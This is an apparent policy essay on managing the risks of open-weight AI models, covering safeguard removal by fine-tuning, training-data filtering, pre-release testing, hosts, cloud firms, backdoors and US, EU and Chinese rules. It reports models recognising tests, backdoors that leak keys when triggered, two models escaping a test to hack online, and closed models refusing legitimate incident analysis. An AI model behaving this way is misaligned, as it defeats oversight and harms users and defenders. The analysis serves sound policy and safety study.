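| Closure of two suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled | 4–18 months |
| Federal rule on one chemical, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, use in the past year −32% | at least 7 years |
| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Use in the past year −35% | partial recovery by 2013 |

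The effects of controls usually last longer when producers have fewer alternatives. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine supply recovers fastest because its makers can easily switch ingredients and move their laboratories. Heroin and cocaine producers cannot move as easily and have fewer chemical substitutes. But methamphetamine producers take time to adapt when a closure removes a very large supplier, as they did in Mexico.

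The cocaine result for 2006 needs more checking. Most of the ingredient studies compare a market before and after a rule, and one research group did much of the work. Midgette and Reuter attribute the long decline in American cocaine use to falling demand, perhaps because methamphetamine became cheaper, and point out that cocaine production in the Andes has grown substantially. Giommoni and colleagues suggest looking at other countries, since nearly all cocaine comes from South America and a real shortage of the chemical should have shown up in those countries too.

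Regulators also have less control over suppliers abroad, which will matter again for open-weight models from other countries. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine ingredients in 2009, traffickers bought the ingredients in neighbouring countries. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer, apparently because Mexican producers filled the gap. A foreign government can close that route if it chooses. After the Mexican closure of 2007, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas.

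People who are addicted will pay more and accept a worse product, so they are slower to quit and suppliers are quicker to return. Dobkin and colleagues warn that a small reduction in supply may mainly deter the least addicted users. A very large reduction can also reach heavier users, as the 1995 arrest figures suggest, but only until new suppliers arrive. Alpert and colleagues conclude that when substitutes are easy to get, treating addiction, including with medication, may work better than restricting supply.

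The danger of the substitute has more influence on the harm a control leaves behind than on how long the control works. The methamphetamine market returned to roughly its old level after 1995, so the closures had a temporary effect and seem to have done little lasting damage. Opioid users moved to heroin and then to fentanyl, and synthetic opioids killed 74,702 Americans in 2023. Governments now want to control fentanyl's ingredients as well, but none of the 26 studies in Giommoni's review covers those ingredients.

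## Released model weights: what can be controlled, and by whom

Methamphetamine producers need fresh ingredients for every batch, so shutting down one supplier can disrupt them for months. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight AI model never needs its supplier again and can copy the file for almost nothing.

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer, and uses the result to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. Facts and skills end up spread across many weights, so nobody can simply look up a dangerous fact and delete it. Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion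 weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

### How safeguards work and fail

During pretraining, a model learns from whatever its text contains, including harmful material. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests. This safety training mostly changes what the model is inclined to answer, and much of the harmful knowledge stays in the weights. Developers may also add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

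The owner of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and receives users' requests there, so it can filter every request, look for patterns of misuse, ban accounts and change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. When outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company brought back the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to take those copies back.

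A downloaded model runs on the user's computer, so the user decides whether to run any filters and can change the weights to remove the model's safeguards. Stripped versions also circulate. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. One person can strip a model and publish the result for everybody, whereas a mechanic who removes emissions controls from diesel pickups has to work on each truck separately.

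Safeguards can also fail by accident. Businesses often fine-tune a downloaded model, training it a little further on their own documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject. The type of protection that earlier research had rated most durable soon stopped working. Merging a model with another or compressing it can have the same effect without making it worse at its normal work, so the business may not notice.

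### Eight places to act

The table lists the points where someone can still reduce the harm, from the first stage of development to the last defence. The numbers are rough.

| Control point | Who acts | How many | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers | A few dozen | All the text, but far too much to read |
| Training that resists changes | Developers | A few dozen | How the model stands up to the attacks they try |
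| Tests before release | Developers and invited testers | A few dozen, with a handful of testers each | What the model does in the tests |
| Decision to release | Developers | A few dozen | Test results and rival models |
| Storing the weights | Hosts such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | A few large ones | Files, descriptions and download counts |
| Running the model | Cloud firms and owners of chips | A few very large firms and many small ones | The customer, and the requests only if the firm runs the model itself |
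| Using it in a product | Businesses | Many thousands | Their own users and the model's behaviour |
| Defence where harm would occur | Makers of DNA, software makers, owners of computer systems | Dozens of DNA makers, millions of system owners | Orders, software flaws and attacks |

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, a user who strips its refusals gains much less. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might teach dangerous biology, about 8% of the total, and trained one version of the model without any of them. For another version, a second program restored some of the flagged documents that were harmless in the last phase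 of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the published test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version that hid the options.

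On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they lost no general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models still knew little about it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred or fewer.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless stand-in texts and questions had cost their makers more than $200,000.

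Filtering may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They removed single tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data without its few medical sentences. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. The effect increased with model size, but Inkling is more than 500 times larger than the biggest model they tested, and medicine is only a proxy for the subjects that worry governments.

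OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, with less encouraging results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. A model can probably still learn most of what a large body of text contains from half of it, so this result does not contradict the experiments that removed everything a filter flagged. But it means outsiders learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't publish how much they removed.

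A user can also get around the filter by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien's filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. The danger may be limited, since a person who has found the passage can also read it. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped, but none of the models withstood the researchers' strongest combined attack.

Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge, such as parts of biology, but much less well for tendencies such as abusive language, which require no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same programming skills. A capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge.

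### Training that resists later changes

Developers have also tried to build safeguards into the finished model that take almost as many resources to remove as training a new one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, review this work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They find that users can often undo current safeguards with a small amount of further training. Some methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model only hide it.

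Researchers have also overestimated how long such safeguards last, because they tested them with attacks that were too weak. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report wider uncertainty about the risks of an open model than about those of a hosted one. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

In July 2026, AISI's testers found that safeguards barely hindered their tests of two leading open models' hacking skills. One model occasionally refused a task, but this did not delay the testers for long. Thinking Machines likewise did not count refusals as a lasting safeguard when it decided whether to release its own model, Inkling.

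A developer could train certain abilities into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release, but researchers have shown this only in small models. Encryption might also restrict who can run or change released weights, but nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a leading model.

### Tests before release

Because safeguards may not last, a test of the model as released is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Wallace and colleagues therefore altered gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

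They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from three Chinese developers. The comparison with open models measured marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. On the biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3 on questions of practical laboratory knowledge, so the two models were close on those questions by either account. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an open model with the same access to the web.

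OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights. Because the researchers put gpt-oss through harmful training but did not do the same with rival open models, they probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders could not check how close gpt-oss had come. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could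 make within 14 working days, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the approval requirement led it to remove one reference to a confidential draft but did not change its conclusions.

Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure for Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and versions of Inkling that the company trained not to refuse. The company found nothing that would add material risk beyond existing open models.

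Such tests are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang).

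Comparing each release with existing models has another weakness, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If each of ten successive releases were 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, no single step would look large, but the total increase would be 63%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change as well as each release.

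### The decision to release

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights, but it can release the model in stages before then. Thinking Machines suggests giving cybersecurity defenders early access, then opening the model to the public under monitoring. Customers could also fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's computers, which would give them much of the benefit of open weights while letting the developer cut off anyone who misuses the model. The developer would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026, first to vetted security partners, then as a hosted service, and finally as a download.

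Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may release green models in full and yellow models only in stages or with restrictions, and must suspend the release of red models. A model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do once modified, and how well society could cope with the harm. The limits should be stricter than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

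The framework has no formula for combining these factors and leaves the result to "holistic judgment". In practice, a company such as Z.AI would be judging its own product, with a commercial interest in the answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage severe risks, but most such commitments are voluntary. Zhang doubts that companies would keep them under pressure.

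If one developer withholds its model's weights, users may find a similar model elsewhere. Most of the capable open models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and the latest models from DeepSeek and Z.AI (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Withholding an American model therefore has a large effect only if that model is well ahead of these.

### How far open models trail closed ones

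In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One had 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

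Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models of February. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the tasks, but in the attack it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not a leader even then. The estimate therefore applies only to the best open model. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

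A lag in months does not measure the difference in ability. A model that equals February's best in June is four months behind, however much the best models have improved since February. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match them.

AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, the next large open model, before its developer published the weights. The test was announced in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. It still did better than GLM-5.2, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*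 notes.

Closed models have since moved further ahead in absolute terms. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model had failed every time. The faster one took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. If open models still lagged by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear by about the middle of 2027.

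### Hosts that store the weights

Thinking Machines put Inkling's full weights on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Most people find open models on that site or a few others. Since developers no longer control access after release, Tse and colleagues regard these hosts and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining places for checks on users. A host could refuse to store versions with their safeguards removed, require identification for certain downloads, or require uploaders to keep the original developer's conditions.

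There is little evidence that placing conditions on the use of released weights works. Tse and colleagues report that these conditions often disappear when someone alters a model and uploads the new version. Researchers can sometimes tell which model an altered version came from, and developers can embed hidden marks in the weights, but a determined user can defeat both techniques.

Deleting a model from a hosting site makes it harder to find, as when Thingiverse removed gun designs, but it doesn't remove the copies already on users' computers or anything people have built with them. For example, Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its Inkling model.

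### Cloud firms and the chips that run the largest models

The largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. A computer running Inkling has to hold all 975 billion weights in fast memory, which takes 975 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Each token uses only 41 billion of the weights, which reduces the computing needed, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. A laptop typically has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, and a leading data-centre chip has roughly 100 to 300. Inkling therefore needs four to ten such chips linked together, in a machine that can cost several hundred thousand dollars. Altering a model of this size takes even more computing.

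For this reason, Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Smaller groups can download a model that somebody else has already altered, but they still need the chips to run it.

Most people who lack the chips can rent them. At $3 an hour each, eight chips cost $24 an hour, which many criminals could afford. The model's size therefore limits who can use it mainly by pushing people towards cloud firms, which usually know who is paying. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so one government could regulate most of these firms.

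A cloud firm that only rents out chips usually cannot tell what its customers are running. A firm that runs the model itself and charges for each request can apply filters, as the owner of a closed model does. These services can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used for comparison.

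Filters at such firms would not stop everyone. Rathi and Radford note that users have found easy ways around even the filters on closed models. There is also little direct evidence of how far checks on cloud customers reduce misuse. Users can avoid the checks by renting abroad, buying their own chips or choosing a smaller model. Inkling-Small has 276 billion weights, less than a third as many as Inkling, and some open models run on a personal device. As small models improve, the need for powerful hardware prevents less misuse.

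### Businesses that deploy open models

A business that runs an open model has to supply the safeguards that the owner of a hosted model would otherwise provide. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance from Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. The companies advise businesses to use a digital signature to check that the file they received is the one the developer published, and to treat an unsigned model as an open risk. They also recommend filters, access limits and human oversight, which a business can update faster than it can retrain a model.

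Testing alone is not enough, because a model can behave normally until it receives a hidden trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted such a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented chip. When triggered, the model leaked a project's passwords and keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. These demonstrations don't show how common tampered models are.

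Most businesses have a reason to follow the guidance, since a leak or a harmful answer would hurt them directly. A parent who locks up a gun benefits from the precaution in the same way. Someone who downloads a model to attack other people gets no such benefit, so guidance to businesses mainly prevents accidents.

### Defences where the harm would occur

Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a copy stripped of its safeguards and already in circulation. Someone who designed a dangerous organism with a model's help would probably still have to buy DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. These companies are well placed to check because they see both the sequence and the customer. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks of this kind among the measures that would make society more resilient. But a buyer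 could go to a company that does not check, and a list of known dangerous sequences may miss a new one.

For hacking, the main defence is to repair software before attackers find its flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could start repairs. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare because AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

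The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but not much. If open models catch up in four months and an organisation takes three months to install a fix, the software maker has one month to find the flaw and write the fix. Millions of owners then have to install it, and an attacker can exploit any who have not. After AISI's December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It also cautioned that the test did not show a model could evade a capable security team.

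## Released model weights: the rules so far and the case for and against limits on release

Binding rules cover few of these control points so far. The US government's most drastic action against AI models, in June 2026, concerned two hosted models, which their owner was able to switch off.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Next Web describes the order as the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

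The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government relaxed the controls on 30 June and the company restored access to Fable 5.

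The directive took effect within hours, faster than any rule on millions of users could have. It was also blunt, because Anthropic could see its customers' accounts but not their nationality. If the two models had been open-weight, the company could not have complied.

US export law mostly does not restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of some advanced closed models, but the rule excluded weights that anyone could download, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations. The government can put a foreign developer on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it, but the listing would not stop an American from downloading the developer's free model.

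### The voluntary federal review

In early June President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

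The White House's AI vetting plan leaves out open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* after officials briefed the industry on 4 August. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials might add open models later, citing people familiar with the meeting.

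The exemption may matter less than it seems. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. An open model that trails them by several months might not be covered anyway.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms. MacCarthy thinks the review is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls like those of June, and that developers of open models therefore escape real pressure. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense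 in testing that version less strictly just because its weights would be public.

### Bills before Congress

None of the bills in this table had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Who would have the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations under a new regulator, which could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release |
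| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluators inside the company, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of advanced models | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release and after substantial changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large operators of AI systems | Ability to shut the system down |
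| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices, and no purchases of software that relies on them |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. For an open model, approval could only work before release, because a regulator who found a problem a week later could not recall the copies already downloaded.

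The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Act would also require a second review after substantial changes. That rule suits a company that updates its own service, but it fits open models badly because thousands of people alter them, most of whom would never report to the NSA.

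The AI Kill Switch Act would hardly affect open models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if training cost over $100m in computing and an operator earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much from them, and even if it did, it could not shut down copies held by others. The bill could still cover a large cloud firm that ran an open model for paying customers.

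The administration has also considered a measure aimed at users, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The penalty would be embarrassment, which deters companies with a reputation to protect but not criminals. Officials have so far not restricted the Chinese developers themselves.

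### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, open or closed, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from supplying some technical documents, unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

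A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, notes that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. The code therefore stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model.

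The law can also treat anyone who modifies a model as a developer. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A small business that adapts a model to its own documents would fall below that threshold, but so would nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards, since that takes far less computing.

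Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material as well. Misuse of this kind is widespread and happens in private on people's own phones, so police could catch few of the users. Apps are easier to stop because they have to advertise and usually need an app store or a payment firm. The ban doesn't stop people from running an altered image model at home, but that takes more skill than using an app, so at least some casual users will probably give up.

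China's main rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to firms that offer generative AI services to the public in China, so they constrain those services much more than model weights downloaded abroad. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found that the rules covered both open and closed models but mostly concerned content, intellectual property and users' rights, and gave less attention to testing for unexpected dangerous behaviour.

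### What hosts require

Hosts set conditions of their own. Hugging Face lets developers "gate" a model, so people must give contact details and accept the terms before downloading it. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after its payment processors objected. The ban shows that a host can act quickly when it depends on another firm, as one would expect from Van Loo's account of private enforcers.

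Licence terms do little to restrain a determined user. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

MacCarthy wants the law to act more directly through hosts, by banning models that fail a safety review. American law can regulate Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would not stop every copy, but MacCarthy expects it to push dangerous models into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold, which ordinary companies avoid.

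### What one more release adds

Opponents of limits often argue that a restricted model adds little to what people can already get. Anthropic used this argument against the June directive, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable. The Next Web notes that supporters of open models made the same argument in July. If people can get the same capability elsewhere, a restriction denies it only to those who follow the rules.

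The argument is sound for comparing one hosted model with another, as Anthropic was doing, but it may not hold for comparing a hosted model with an open one. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model, and its owner's filters and monitoring stop all but 100. If someone then publishes an equally capable open model, all 1,000 may succeed, provided they can run it. A test of ability alone would show no marginal risk. An open model's marginal risk should therefore be measured mainly against other open models.

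Even with the right comparison, small increases can add up over successive releases, as Concordia AI and Z.AI recognise in their framework. Özcan and colleagues write that developers do not share a standard, so one company can do very little testing and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Defenders of open release answer that nobody has yet seen a catastrophe from an open model, and that rules should respond to real harm. The signatories of the July 2026 open-weights letter ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence of safety, because nobody systematically tracks whether models have crossed a dangerous threshold.

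A regulator can address both sides' arguments with two tests. The first would measure how much a release adds to what the best available open model can already do. The second would set a fixed ceiling, such as a level of help with biological weapons that no open model may exceed, however capable its rivals are. A ceiling achieves little once a foreign developer has passed it, but it would stop successive companies from using one another's releases to justify their own.

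### Irreversible release and its benefits

More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Meta, signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that developers cannot control weights once released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban because they think the benefits outweigh these risks.

Lower cost is the easiest benefit of open models to document. A House of Representatives report examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, use Chinese open models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies buy access from the developer. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". Anysphere built its coding model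 on Kimi K2.5.

Released weights also give users privacy and control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to another company, and its supplier cannot withdraw the model or raise the price. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable overnight in June, which would not have happened with a downloaded model.

Researchers also need weights. The experiments on filtering training data required training and altering models freely, which a hosted service rarely allows. The letter's signatories argue that outside researchers who can examine a model will find flaws and build better safeguards.

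The best evidence for the defensive value of open models comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet over about four days, Mitchell reports. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model they could run on their own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

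A cautious supplier turned away Hugging Face, a legitimate user. A closed developer could have vetted the company and lifted the filters for it, so the case doesn't prove that every defender needs open weights. But vetting takes time, which a firm under attack may not have. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while a small open model running on each one might.

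Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days after the letter. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says it has never asked for a ban on open weights. Amodei accepts that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus fairly quickly from easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

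These two views are partly compatible, because hacking and biology differ in how fast defenders can respond. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines within days, though owners may be slow to install it. Nobody can build immunity across a population that quickly. The case for openness is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, and a single rule would not suit both.

The benefits also come mostly from ordinary models. The signatories recommend cheap, specialised models for everyday work and the most advanced ones only for the hardest problems. Limiting only a handful of the most capable models would therefore preserve most of the savings and privacy. It is harder to say how much such a limit would hinder research and defence. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open models and had to infer it from older research on open-source software.

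### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer would open a model further as it gathered evidence that the risks were manageable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel return to the idea in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* and argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society could make open models safer.

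The argument for tiers is that a developer that wrongly holds back a safe model can publish it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the release. This justifies more caution than a simple average of harms and benefits would suggest. However, a six-month delay to a safe model would hold up some medical research or software repair, and a rival may publish a similar model in the meantime.

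Anthropic wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks (the last being that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend). This is compatible with tiers, and the tests would then determine whether open models pose extra risk. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, in the title of a 2026 article that begins *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

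There is also a practical objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. This understates the difference, because the owner of a closed model can notice the attempt and cut the user off. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did before their releases.

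Test results should also have consequences. Developers now decide how to respond to them, but all three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would give that decision to a regulator, at least for models that look dangerous.

### Do limits protect incumbents?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones take customers from them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models in July 2026, and notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Stout argues that a ban would give a few American firms a legally protected market.

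Anthropic replies that the measures it supports are not bans. It would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Amodei adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies without addressing the dangers that worry him, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

OpenAI and Google did not sign the July letter at first, but they did within days. Masnick suggests that their absence had become the focus of attention. Their signatures make it harder to claim that all the closed developers want to suppress open models, though signing is easy and does not show how a company lobbies in private.

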